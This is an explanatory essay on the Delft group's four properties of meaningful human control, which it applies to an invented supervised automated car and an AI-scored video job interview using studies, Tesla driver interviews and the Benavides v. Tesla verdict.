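# Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues on meaningful human control: the automated car and AI-based hiring as worked cases

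## The four properties and why two cases were chosen

Meaningful human control means that people stay in control of what an AI system does, so that others can fairly hold them morally responsible for it. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, credit it to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that began arguing in 2013 for a legal requirement of such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" excludes token control. For example, a soldier who presses a fire button whenever prompted by a computer is involved in the attack, but may have no idea what the shot will do. Researchers have since applied the concept to cars, medicine and recruitment.

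In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) tried to make the concept usable for engineers by proposing four properties for a human-AI system. They treat the people and the AI that interact during operation as one system, to be designed and judged as a whole. The paper circulated as a preprint in 2021 and appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in May 2022. All thirteen authors worked in AiTech, a research programme on meaningful human control at Delft University of Technology. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, Maria Luce Lupetti, Evgeni Aizenberg, Niek Beckers and Arkady Zgonnikov share first authorship. Cavalcante Siebert, an electrical engineer by training and now an assistant professor at Delft, develops methods that combine machine learning with symbolic approaches and with theories of ethics and human behaviour, according to his TU Delft profile page.

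### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap opens when a system causes harm and no person can properly be held responsible for it. The Delft group takes the idea from Matthias (2004), who argued in *The responsibility gap* that the makers and operators of learning machines can no longer predict what those machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. He argued that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

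Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues identify other sources of the problem besides learning. Even a system's programmers may be unable to explain its decisions, and responsibility becomes diffuse when many people with different levels of expertise deal with the same system. Some of those people, such as pedestrians near an automated car, never chose to deal with it. Where supervision is light, people may notice harm only after it has happened.

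A fatal crash in Florida shows why naming a responsible person in advance does not settle whether that person deserves the blame. On 1 March 2019 Jeremy Banner switched on his Tesla's Autopilot, and about ten seconds later a truck with a semi-trailer turned onto the road ahead. The car went under the trailer at full speed and Banner died. Manufacturers such as Tesla hold that the driver is responsible at all times. Discussing that position in a TU Delft interview, *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, one of the thirteen authors, said that in many such accidents the human cannot realistically intervene in time. The driver then becomes a "moral crumple zone", who has to sort out whatever the automation cannot handle.

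### Tracking and tracing

The four properties build on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which adapted a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the machine as part of the mechanism and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Van den Hoven also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so it is more a continuation of the theory than an outside test of it.

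Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain it with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the room's temperature but stays still when only the humidity changes, so it tracks temperature but not humidity. Similarly, a system tracks someone's moral reasons if its behaviour would change when those reasons changed.

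Good results alone do not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, seemingly without fail. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking therefore concerns what a system would do in circumstances that have not come up yet, and correct outputs are weak evidence of that unless they cover varied circumstances.

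Tracing requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. In the thermometer example, tracing would fail if the instrument moved the mercury at random, or if the person reading it did not know that mercury expands and contracts.

The relevant understanding may come well before the harm. A drunk driver cannot make responsible decisions at the moment of a crash, but we hold the driver responsible because of the earlier decision to drink before driving. With an AI system, someone else may have made the earlier decision, perhaps a designer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the same person understands what the system can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. They imagine programmers who know the limits of a weapon but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who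 accept responsibility for its use but overestimate the weapon. The organisation as a whole has the necessary understanding, but no individual has all of it, so nobody meets the tracing condition and a responsibility gap opens.

### From two conditions to four properties

An engineer who reads these conditions learns what to achieve but rather little about how to achieve it. On tracking, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask who the relevant person is in a given situation, how a system is supposed to recognise a moral reason, and whether every AI system now needs a moral sense of its own. They raise a similar question about tracing, asking whether the software should detect if its user understands it or whether an organisation should have protocols that determine who may use it and when.

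Part of this vagueness was deliberate. The 2018 definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human ones, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left the norms of each setting to determine whose reasons count. An automated car, for instance, should follow the traffic rules set by the public authority, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. A philosophical theory can sensibly leave this question open, but a design team has to settle it before building anything.

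The Delft group developed the four properties through what it calls abductive thinking, a structured kind of brainstorming borrowed from the design researcher Kees Dorst. The designer starts with the value to achieve (here, meaningful human control) and the working principle that should achieve it (tracking and tracing), and looks for solutions that apply the principle. Researchers from engineering, computer science, philosophy of technology, ethnography and design proposed ideas, grouped them by theme and condensed the themes into the properties. Abbink told TU Delft that five postdocs from different disciplines had met weekly in open "agora" meetings, and that the joint paper took three years.

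This procedure is a reasonable way to find candidate properties, but it does not derive them, so there could be a fifth that nobody involved thought of. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore claim that the four properties are necessary for meaningful human control, but not that they are sufficient.

### What each property requires

The first property is a moral operational design domain, or moral ODD, which is the stated set of situations in which a system both can and ought to operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the idea from car engineering, where an "operational design domain" is the conditions in which a driving system is meant to function, such as types of road, weather and expected encounters with pedestrians. Outside that domain, a human driver is responsible.

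Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hammer. A person can use a hammer to injure someone, but ought to use it to drive nails. Common sense sets the boundary, and if a user crosses it, we blame the user and not the manufacturer, unless the hammer was faulty and its head came loose. The boundary is much less obvious for a complex human-AI system, and the people concerned may disagree about it, so somebody has to write it down.

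The property requires an explicitly stated boundary and an AI that stays inside it. Known techniques can enforce the physical part of the boundary. Geofencing, for example, confines a vehicle to a mapped area, and flight protection systems stop a pilot from steering an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral boundaries are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore leave it to people, not the AI, to decide when a system may depart from its moral ODD. People may also decide that a given context should have no AI in it. Keeping the system within bounds supports the tracking condition, and stating the bounds explicitly supports the tracing condition by making designers and users aware of what they are answerable for.

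The second property, **shared representations**, requires people and AI to have mutually compatible understandings of the task, of each other and of the reasons at stake. This mainly serves tracking, since a system cannot respond to a reason that nothing in it represents. The understandings need not be identical, but people need a fair picture of what the AI cannot do, or they will rely on it too much, and the AI needs a workable model of human limits, such as slow reactions. Both have to be updatable, because the reasons that matter can change with time and place.

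How an AI could acquire a representation of human reasons is itself a research problem. The authors consider inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which an algorithm observes what someone does and infers the goals that would make this behaviour rational. They doubt that it is enough by itself, because human planning departs systematically from the rationality that the method assumes. For example, someone who keeps putting off a medical appointment may still value their health.

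**Property 3: ability and control authority.** Ability is what an agent is actually capable of controlling. It covers perceiving the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out, and it includes having the tools and the time to do so. Control authority is what the agent is permitted or enabled to control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule about the two from Flemisch and colleagues, who study cooperation between humans and automated vehicles:

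ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility

No one should have authority over a task they can't perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. Only the first half of this rule applies to an AI agent, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only humans have.

In section 3.3.1, the authors once reverse the first half and write that authority "should not be smaller than ability". This must be a slip, because shortly before it they write that an agent's authority should not exceed its ability, and their examples fit only that version. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the AI's recommendations has more authority than ability, and the authors present this as a defect.

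The property plausibly helps with both tracking and tracing, though Siebert and colleagues do not assign it to either condition. A person who can really intervene can bring the system back into its moral ODD, which helps with tracking, and someone who stays practised and attentive is more likely to have the understanding that tracing requires. The inequality limits how much each person can answer for, but it does not guarantee that everyone's shares add up to the whole. A company could respect the rule for every employee and still have a responsibility gap.

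The fourth property, which supports tracing, requires two links between actions and people. The forward link holds when a person making a morally weighty decision about the system knows at the time that they are responsible for that decision, even if the AI carries it out. The backward link holds when investigators can readily identify the human decisions that led to any given outcome.

Neither link can replace the other. If everybody involved decided conscientiously but kept no record, the forward link holds, but an investigator cannot work back from the harm to the decisions behind it. The forward link is missing when every decision was logged but the people deciding thought the consequences were someone else's concern. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to log and report all relevant decisions on design, use and policy so that outsiders can inspect whether tracing holds. They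 concede that this may be more demanding than tracing as the 2018 account defined it.

The difficulty is the number of people and components involved. When TU Delft's interviewer suggested that linking complex software to one person must be very hard, Abbink agreed, and said that "at least one" person often means organisations and groups in practice. But the programmers and commanders in the 2018 example were also a group, and their collective knowledge did not help. Abbink also demands that all the people and organisations involved be aware of their own responsibility, which would deal with the programmers' half of that failure but would not correct the commanders' overestimate of the weapon.

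### Why a car and a job interview

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the properties with two invented cases: a car that drives itself under a driver's supervision, and a system that scores recorded job interviews. Both can seriously harm people, the car by injuring them and the hiring system by rejecting them unfairly or discriminating against them. The researchers chose these cases because they differ in time pressure, physical embodiment and the people they affect.

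Because of these differences, the two cases test different properties. A driver may have only seconds to act, so the property most likely to be lacking is the ability to control the car. An employer has days and could in principle look into any score before acting on it, so lack of time is a poor excuse, and the more important question is whether anyone understands what the score means. A car moves among bystanders and its failures tend to be visible, whereas an applicant may never learn of an unfair interview score. If the same four properties reveal the faults in both cases, that is some reason to think they apply beyond car engineering.

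That reason carries only modest weight, since Siebert and colleagues wrote the cases themselves. The choice also followed the group's existing work. TU Delft quotes Abbink as saying that the researchers had published many papers on both mobility and recruitment algorithms.

The authors number the properties without prescribing an order, but the dependencies among them suggest one. Shared representations have to include the reasons set out in the moral ODD, so the domain comes first. People can use their authority well only if they understand the system and their own role in it. Linking an action to a person is fair only if they had the ability and authority to act otherwise. A design team would therefore state the domain, align the representations, match authority to ability, and then link actions to people.

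## The supervised car, checked against the four properties

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe their hypothetical car in a footnote. It keeps its lane and speed, detects and responds to objects and events, and deals with pedestrians and other vehicles. Through extensive tests on public roads, its machine-learning components learned to recognise objects and predict behaviour. In normal circumstances the car can finish a whole trip without help, and the manufacturer's advertising emphasises this. The driver must still supervise it constantly and be able to take over when requested. The driver may take their hands off the wheel, and the car does not monitor whether they are awake or watching the road. When the car needs help, it displays a message and sounds a loud alarm.

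Siebert and colleagues call this car "conditionally automated", which does not quite fit. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and conditional automation is level 3. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues explain in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) that the person in the driver's seat still counts as driving at levels 0 to 2 and must supervise constantly. At level 3 that person is not driving, but must resume when the system requests it. Because the invented car requires constant supervision, it is level 2 at most. The level affects blame, because a driver who looks away until the alarm sounds is using a level 3 car as intended but neglecting their duty in a level 2 car.

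The 2022 paper uses the car for scattered illustrations and doesn't state whether it meets any of the four properties. Any property-by-property check is therefore a reconstruction. The requirements come from the Delft group, but readers have to infer most of the car's faults from the footnote.

### Property 1: the car has no stated domain

A moral ODD for a car has to include reasons that conflict. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention safety, shorter travel times and personal freedom, such as more independence for older people. An 80-year-old who has given up driving at night would gain more from the car than most customers, but might also react more slowly when the alarm sounds. Somebody has to decide before the car goes on sale whether it should carry this person along a motorway in the dark, and better sensors will not settle that question.

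The footnote contains no such decision. It refers to "normal circumstances" without defining them. At a minimum, the manufacturer would have to state which roads, speeds, weather and drivers the car is intended for, and which reasons take priority when reasons conflict. The Delft group recommends interviews and workshops to find out which reasons matter, and these should presumably include pedestrians as well as customers. The training data also limits which conditions the manufacturer can honestly include. If the road tests took place mostly in dry weather, for example, the manufacturer has little basis for including snow.

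Once the domain is defined, geofencing can keep the automation off roads outside it. Envelope protection, the aircraft technique that blocks a pilot's unsafe commands, could limit what the car does on the remaining roads, perhaps by keeping its speed low enough to stop within the range of its sensors. People first have to agree on how to weigh an older person's independence against a cyclist's safety, because neither technique can determine that part of the boundary.

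### Property 2: driver and car can misread each other

The most dangerous mismatch is over who is driving. If the driver assumes that the car has control while the software is set up as if the driver does, nobody is steering. The invented car makes this more likely because its advertising encourages drivers to think it can manage alone and its software doesn't monitor them. The alarm would sound the same way for an attentive driver and a sleeping one.

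The car therefore needs a display that always shows who has control, and a way to check that the driver is watching. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also suggest that an AI system can test whether a person has noticed its intentions before it commits to a decision. For instance, a car might begin a lane change slowly and continue only if the driver seems to be following the manoeuvre.

Mismatches of this kind seem to be common in real cars. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop with eleven experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The participants agreed that drivers of level 2 and level 3 cars often trust the automation too much and sometimes do not know which mode the car is in. They also thought manufacturers often overstate what their systems can do. These are the opinions of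 a small invited group, so they show that specialists are worried but not how often drivers are confused.

The car also needs to represent the people outside it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask whether a pedestrian's position and path are enough, or whether the car should also represent height, age, goals and intentions. They leave the answer to the designers. It plausibly depends on the moral ODD. On a motorway, anyone on foot is a reason to brake, whatever their age. Near a school, a car that cannot tell a child from an adult will probably underestimate how suddenly the child may run into the road. A manufacturer that includes school streets in the domain therefore has a harder recognition problem to solve.

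### Property 3: the driver has the authority but often not the ability

The driver formally has complete authority over the car and can steer, brake, accelerate or take back control at any moment. But authority should not exceed ability, and using the car gradually reduces the driver's ability. Drivers tend to lose track of the traffic after watching the car drive well for an hour, and their manual driving gets worse when they rarely practice it. They may also adapt in unhelpful ways, such as speeding when the car assists with the steering.

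A late alarm makes this worse, as some simple arithmetic shows (the example is not in the 2022 paper). At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres per second, so if the alarm sounds two seconds before the car reaches a hazard, the hazard is about 56 metres away. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, put the time that drivers need to take over at 2 to 26 seconds, citing a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton. Even the fastest driver in this range would regain control only as the car reached the hazard, still at full speed. Stopping takes further distance. If we assume firm braking at 7 m/s², the car needs

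27.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 55 metres

Even the driver who responds fastest would therefore need the alarm about 111 metres, or four seconds, before the hazard. A driver who took 26 seconds would travel 722 metres before touching the brake. People hurry in an emergency, so the slowest response times may be a poor guide here, but a two-second warning is too short even for the fastest driver.

As a manufacturer could reply, a driver who is supervising properly will have seen the hazard before the alarm. The alarm therefore protects only drivers who hardly need it. Everyone else's safety depends on constant attention, which this car does nothing to maintain.

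The car needs to sound its alarm earlier, with a lead time that the manufacturer bases on how long drivers take to respond. If the driver does not respond, the car needs a fallback, such as slowing down and stopping at the roadside. It should also draw the driver's attention back to the road during the trip, before there is an emergency. Earlier alarms and fallbacks do not help if the car fails to detect that it is in trouble, for example because it does not recognise an obstacle.

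Shared control partly avoids this weakness. The driver and the automation control the car together at all times, for example by both applying force to the steering wheel, so there is no sudden handover. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider it promising for situations that can change quickly. The drawback is commercial, since a driver who keeps steering does not get the hands-free trip that the manufacturer advertises.

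### What Tesla drivers report

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, looked at how drivers behave with cars already on the road. They reanalysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, an early-access system that also makes turns and changes lanes off the highway. They left out the other four, which were in German. They compared the drivers' accounts with Tesla's instructions to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to intervene and remain responsible for the car.

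The drivers generally knew these rules and accepted that they were responsible, but they followed them selectively. Thirty-nine mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel and thirteen with one. Some rested a hand on the wheel or jiggled it just enough for the sensor to detect it. Drivers tended to be more watchful with Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot, which they trusted more. One said of Autopilot, "I'm typically less prepared because I'm more relaxed". If this pattern is general, improving the automation may well reduce the driver's readiness for the failures that remain.

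Suryana and colleagues also examined tracking, checking whether four safety features worked as Tesla describes and whether drivers felt safe with them. Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping did well on both counts in more than 80% of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver said the braking had prevented a crash, while others complained that the car braked for nonexistent obstacles or missed debris on the road. Sometimes a feature did what Tesla intended but still alarmed the driver, for example when a car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. The researchers conclude that neither system fully satisfies the conditions of meaningful human control.

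The sample was self-selected. The interviewers recruited through online Tesla groups and personal referrals, and Tesla had admitted people to the Beta partly on the basis of their safety scores. These drivers are probably more enthusiastic and more careful than average, so their praise for the cars is less informative, while the lapses they admit are more informative. The interviewers had not set out to study meaningful human control, and the researchers coded the answers afterwards. The counts therefore include only people who happened to mention a habit, and others may have the same habit.

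A deeper problem is that the study uses Tesla's instructions as its standard for the driver. Under property 3, it is an open question whether it is fair to give the driver all these duties. A driver could keep both hands on the wheel for an entire trip and still be unable to take over in two seconds.

### How people and courts assign the blame

If responsibility should not exceed ability, we would expect people to blame drivers less when they were less able to prevent a crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded twelve who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five short stories about a driver called Robyn. In all of them the car drives well for a long time, suddenly requests a takeover and crashes when Robyn fails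 to respond. Robyn is attentive in one story. In the other four, Robyn is distracted for a shorter or longer time, either deliberately (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or unintentionally (thinking about dinner, daydreaming about a holiday).

Participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control on 100-point scales, then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were. They rated distracted drivers as much less aware, with a coefficient of about 31 points in the statistical model. The actual gap may be larger, at about 46 points, because Beckers and colleagues coded attentive drivers as −1 and distracted drivers as ½, which puts the groups 1.5 units apart.

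Lower perceived ability did not measurably reduce blame. By the model's estimate, participants assigned 0.7 points less responsibility to a driver they rated ten points less able, with a 99% confidence interval from 2.3 points less to 0.7 points more. A small effect is possible, but it would not be close to the proportional reduction one might expect from the rule. Participants also did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer, and they judged a daydreaming driver about as harshly as one who had chosen to read the news.

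Many participants justified this by pointing out that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and should have known that it needed supervision. This resembles the reasoning about drunk drivers, whom we blame for the earlier decision to drink. The comparison works only if the driver understood, when choosing the car, that attention fades during long supervision. Most people know that alcohol impairs their driving, but probably far fewer know this, and the manufacturer's advertising suggests the opposite.

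A vignette study of blame can show what people think but not whether they are right. The title refers to crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", but nobody drove a car in this experiment, and the premise comes from earlier research on attention and takeovers. The study did not tell participants about that research, and 201 of the 250 said they rarely or never drove with partial automation. More experience or information might change their answers. The responsibility question was also deliberately broad, so a high rating could mean that a participant thought Robyn caused the crash, broke a rule or deserved moral blame.

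A Florida jury did assign part of the responsibility to the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jurors in Benavides v. Tesla found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). They awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

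The verdict may not stand, because Tesla has appealed. Judge Beth Bloom had refused to overturn it in February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and there was no sign of a ruling by early September.

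The verdict fits property 3 insofar as the driver's duty to supervise did not free the manufacturer from all responsibility, but it does not confirm the property. McGee was reaching for a phone, which is different from attention that fades during a long and uneventful drive. A 33% share also does not measure how able he was to intervene, and the rule about ability and authority does not produce percentages. We cannot compare the jury's figure directly with Beckers and colleagues' ratings, because their participants rated each party separately instead of dividing 100% among them.

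The appeal could also affect whether the law enforces the design requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants the court to reject a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). If the court agrees, manufacturers may have less reason to add safeguards, such as better driver monitoring, before they become industry standard.

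### Property 4: connecting the car's actions to people

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the forward link with a car that recognises an accident ahead, slows down and pulls off the road. It should then remind the driver of the duty to help possible victims. Because the car stopped by itself, the driver might otherwise stay seated and assume that it has dealt with the situation.

The invented car's alarm does something similar in a cruder way, by prompting the driver to take over. But the forward link must also cover the people who designed and sold the car. Those who decided not to monitor the driver, set the timing of the alarm, or approved the advertising should each have known at the time that they shared responsibility for that decision. The Tesla interviews suggest that drivers, at least, often do accept responsibility. But accepting it does not give them control if they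 are unable to intervene, and it may make them easier to blame.

Two problems complicate the backward link. The first is the **problem of many hands**, which arises when several people contribute to an outcome and it is unclear who is responsible. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian at dusk. An engineer may have chosen training data with few night scenes, a manager may have cut the driver monitoring to save money, and the driver may have been looking at the scenery. Each contribution might have been harmless without the others.

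The **problem of many things** is that technical components also interact. A dirty camera might produce a poor image, the recognition software might then classify the pedestrian as a shadow, and the brakes might respond late. An investigator has to work out this sequence before asking which person should have prevented it. Researchers have begun to model how much a human contributes to causing such an outcome, though so far under simplifying assumptions.

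The footnote does not mention any records. To satisfy property 4, the car would have to log who had control, what its sensors detected, when the alarm sounded and how the driver responded. The manufacturer would also have to record its design decisions, the reasons for them and who made them. The car's log alone would make it easy to find the driver's two seconds of inaction, but it would not reveal the company's decision to allow only two seconds.

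The experts in Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop considered current driving tests outdated because they test manual driving, not the supervision of automation. They proposed assessing drivers repeatedly. They also proposed continuous safety certification for the cars, covering both software and hardware, because manufacturers can change a car's behaviour remotely after the sale. After such a change, a driver's knowledge of the car may be out of date, and an investigator who does not know which version was running at the time of a crash cannot identify the people whose decisions shaped it.

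## The AI-scored job interview, checked against the four properties

The second invented case also comes from a footnote. An employer writes interview questions in advance, and applicants record their answers on video. Software scores each applicant's suitability by correlating facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice with traits such as creativity, willingness to learn and conscientiousness. It learned these correlations from interviews with the employer's current staff, paired with their annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system automatically lists the applicants for the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer get an explanation of them.

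The employer adopted the software because first-round selection used to take a lot of time and extra staff, and the software is cheaper. The employer also wants a more diverse workforce and believes that software discriminates less than people do.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give no overall verdict on this system either. They comment on the conflicting reasons behind it, the meaning of competence, the manager's role and the candidate's lack of feedback. The system's other faults are inferred from the footnote.

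### Property 1: the employer's reasons and the candidate's

The 2022 paper mentions reducing discrimination and attracting more applicants on the employer's side, and autonomy over self-representation on the candidate's side. This autonomy is a person's ability to present their own identity, experience and aspirations, and to influence how others see them.

The footnote describes only the employer's reasons. To state a moral ODD, the employer would also have to consult applicants, and then specify which jobs, traits and people the software may assess. Someone with facial paralysis or a stammer may look or sound very different from the staff in the training videos, and the employer would need to offer this person another way to apply.

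The design also works against the employer's wish for diversity. Software that learns from current staff and their appraisals will favour people who resemble the staff managers already rate highly. Van der Ploeg (2021), in the Delft master's thesis *The Meaning in Hiring*, describes this problem at Amazon. The company began building a system to rank CVs in 2014, noticed by 2015 that it systematically excluded women, and disbanded the team in 2017. An employer who cares about diversity should therefore compare pass rates across groups before relying on the scores.

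### Property 2: what "competence" means

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think the key thing to align in hiring is the meaning of competence. Soft skills such as teamwork and creativity mean different things in different jobs, and people can reasonably disagree about them.

Nothing in the invented system aligns these meanings. A hospital using it to hire nurses may think of creativity as finding a workaround when equipment fails, while a candidate talks about painting. In the software, "creativity" stands for whatever facial expressions, words and tones of voice went with good appraisals. If managers rewarded cheerfulness in those appraisals, a cheerful candidate might score well on creativity. The hospital would have to agree with its staff and with job seekers on what the word means for this job, and tell candidates that meaning before they record anything.

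In 2023, Evgeni Aizenberg, one of the paper's five first authors, made the more radical argument, with Dennis and van den Hoven, that some traits do not suit this kind of scoring, however carefully the employer defines them.

Their argument starts from the assumption in psychometric tests that a trait is a stable quantity with one true value. If someone scores differently on two occasions, the tester attributes the difference to measurement error. This is reasonable for the ability to lift a given weight, where the meaning of the number is obvious. But what counts as good teamwork depends on the colleagues and the setting, and people work it out among themselves. A person might lead one team and quietly support another, and be good at teamwork in both. Testers who look for one true value treat this variation as error, although the employer may need to know about it.

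Aizenberg and colleagues imagine an applicant, Paul, who describes how his team covered for sick colleagues during the pandemic. He can notice and correct a misunderstanding in a face-to-face interview. If the interview is recorded, however, the employer receives a teamwork score and may never watch Paul's video if the score is low. The researchers conclude that imposing a non-negotiable score on traits like teamwork is scientifically and morally unacceptable.

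This argument may be too broad. Aizenberg and colleagues acknowledge that traditional hiring tests share these assumptions, so it would also rule out many assessments that involve no AI. The face-to-face interview is also a generous comparison, because an employer with 1,000 applicants will not talk to all of them. The realistic alternative may be someone skimming CVs, which gives Paul no chance to explain himself either. One of van der Ploeg's participants preferred the AI interview to a hiring manager who looks at a CV for five seconds.

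An employer could also reply that the score doesn't have to measure teamwork as long as it predicts who will do well in the job. This avoids assuming that teamwork has a true value, but the employer would then need evidence that the predictions are accurate, and should stop presenting the number as a teamwork score. The training data would also still depend on the disputed judgement, because the appraisals are managers' opinions about the same context-dependent qualities.

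Despite these objections, we can still draw the narrower conclusion that a fixed score for a negotiable trait should not be enough to reject someone. This is enough to rule out the invented system, which rejects people this way. If the full argument holds, the moral ODD would also have to exclude creativity and probably willingness to learn. Conscientiousness is more plausibly a stable trait, but little of the product would be left. The employer might then decide under property 1 not to use the system at all, and the other three properties would no longer matter.

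Van der Ploeg looked for a way to keep the software while giving candidates more control. Seven students and recent graduates took a mock AI interview and then received a report that deliberately misrepresented their answers. They complained that they could not steer the conversation, ask questions or tell what the employer wanted to hear. In a later round, three design students could correct the system's interpretation of their answers. They valued this, but felt that the written transcript lost much of what they had meant, and that feedback after the interview came too late to help them.

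The thesis therefore proposes that candidates should get feedback during the interview, that everyone should know what to expect of the system, and that there should be a way to involve a person when something goes wrong. In 2021, van der Ploeg regarded meaningful conversation as an unsolved problem for AI. Giving feedback during the interview is more practical now because current language models can ask a candidate follow-up questions.

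The thesis does not refute Aizenberg and colleagues, though. A researcher played the AI, so the experiment could not show what happens to an answer when software turns it into a number. Van der Ploeg acknowledges this and concedes that avoiding AI is currently the best way to protect self-representation. Van der Ploeg still argues for a redesign, because the pressure on employers is too great for them to give up the software.

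Candidates' beliefs about what the software rewards also affect how they behave. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them, apparently because they believed that AI gives more weight to analytical traits. In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI.

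These differences are small, but they can matter near a pass mark. Goergen and colleagues calculated that 27% of participants would be selected only under AI assessment with an example threshold of 6. The participants were rating themselves for a hypothetical application, so the figure may not carry over to video interviews. It still suggests a problem with the training data, because candidates need to impress an algorithm, which the current employees presumably did not have to do to keep their jobs.

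Better information could correct candidates' mistaken beliefs. When the researchers asked participants to consider why their expectations of the AI might be wrong, the shift towards analytical answers disappeared. But candidates could also use an accurate description of what the software rewards to work out what to fake.

### Property 3: a manager who sees only the shortlist

The employer has the authority to set the pass mark and decide whom to hire, but a manager who merely signs off on the AI's recommendations is much like the driver whose attention has faded. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that candidates are less able to represent themselves without a feedback mechanism, and that the employer would have no control over the system if scores arrived only after selection.

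The invented system does deliver its scores in time, but the shortlist takes away much of the manager's control anyway. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 150 pass. Suppose also that 200 of the applicants are in fact suitable, and that the software passes half of them. (These numbers are made up for illustration and do not come from the paper.)

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suitable | 100 | 100 | 200 |
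| Unsuitable | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The software has made 150 mistakes by passing 50 unsuitable people and rejecting 100 suitable ones. A manager with perfect judgement who watches every shortlisted video can reject the 50 unsuitable people, but can't recover the 100 suitable ones, because none of the 850 rejected candidates appear on the shortlist.

The manager therefore needs access to the rejected candidates while the selection is still open. At ten minutes per video, watching all 850 would take about 142 hours, which would defeat the purpose of the software. But unlike a driver with two seconds to react, the manager has time to check a random sample. A sample of 50 would take a little over eight hours and contain about six suitable people on average. Most of the other suitable candidates would still be missed, but the employer would learn that the pass mark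 or the software needs correcting.

Watching more videos helps only if the manager's judgement is reasonably independent of the scores. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each task, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications and signalled their race through names and memberships. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When a simulated AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

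The AI probably had more influence because the candidates were matched on qualifications. When two candidates are equally good, its recommendation is a convenient tiebreaker, and people might resist it more if it favoured someone clearly worse. But close calls are common in hiring, and a tiebreaker that always favours the same group is still discriminatory.

Professionals also seem susceptible to biased AI advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality. The other used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers told participants that relying on it might lead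 them to discriminate. Participants followed the two systems equally often.

The participants had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory hiring model. Gaudeul and colleagues paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and that model was more accurate, at 91% against 85%. Real recruiters may face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

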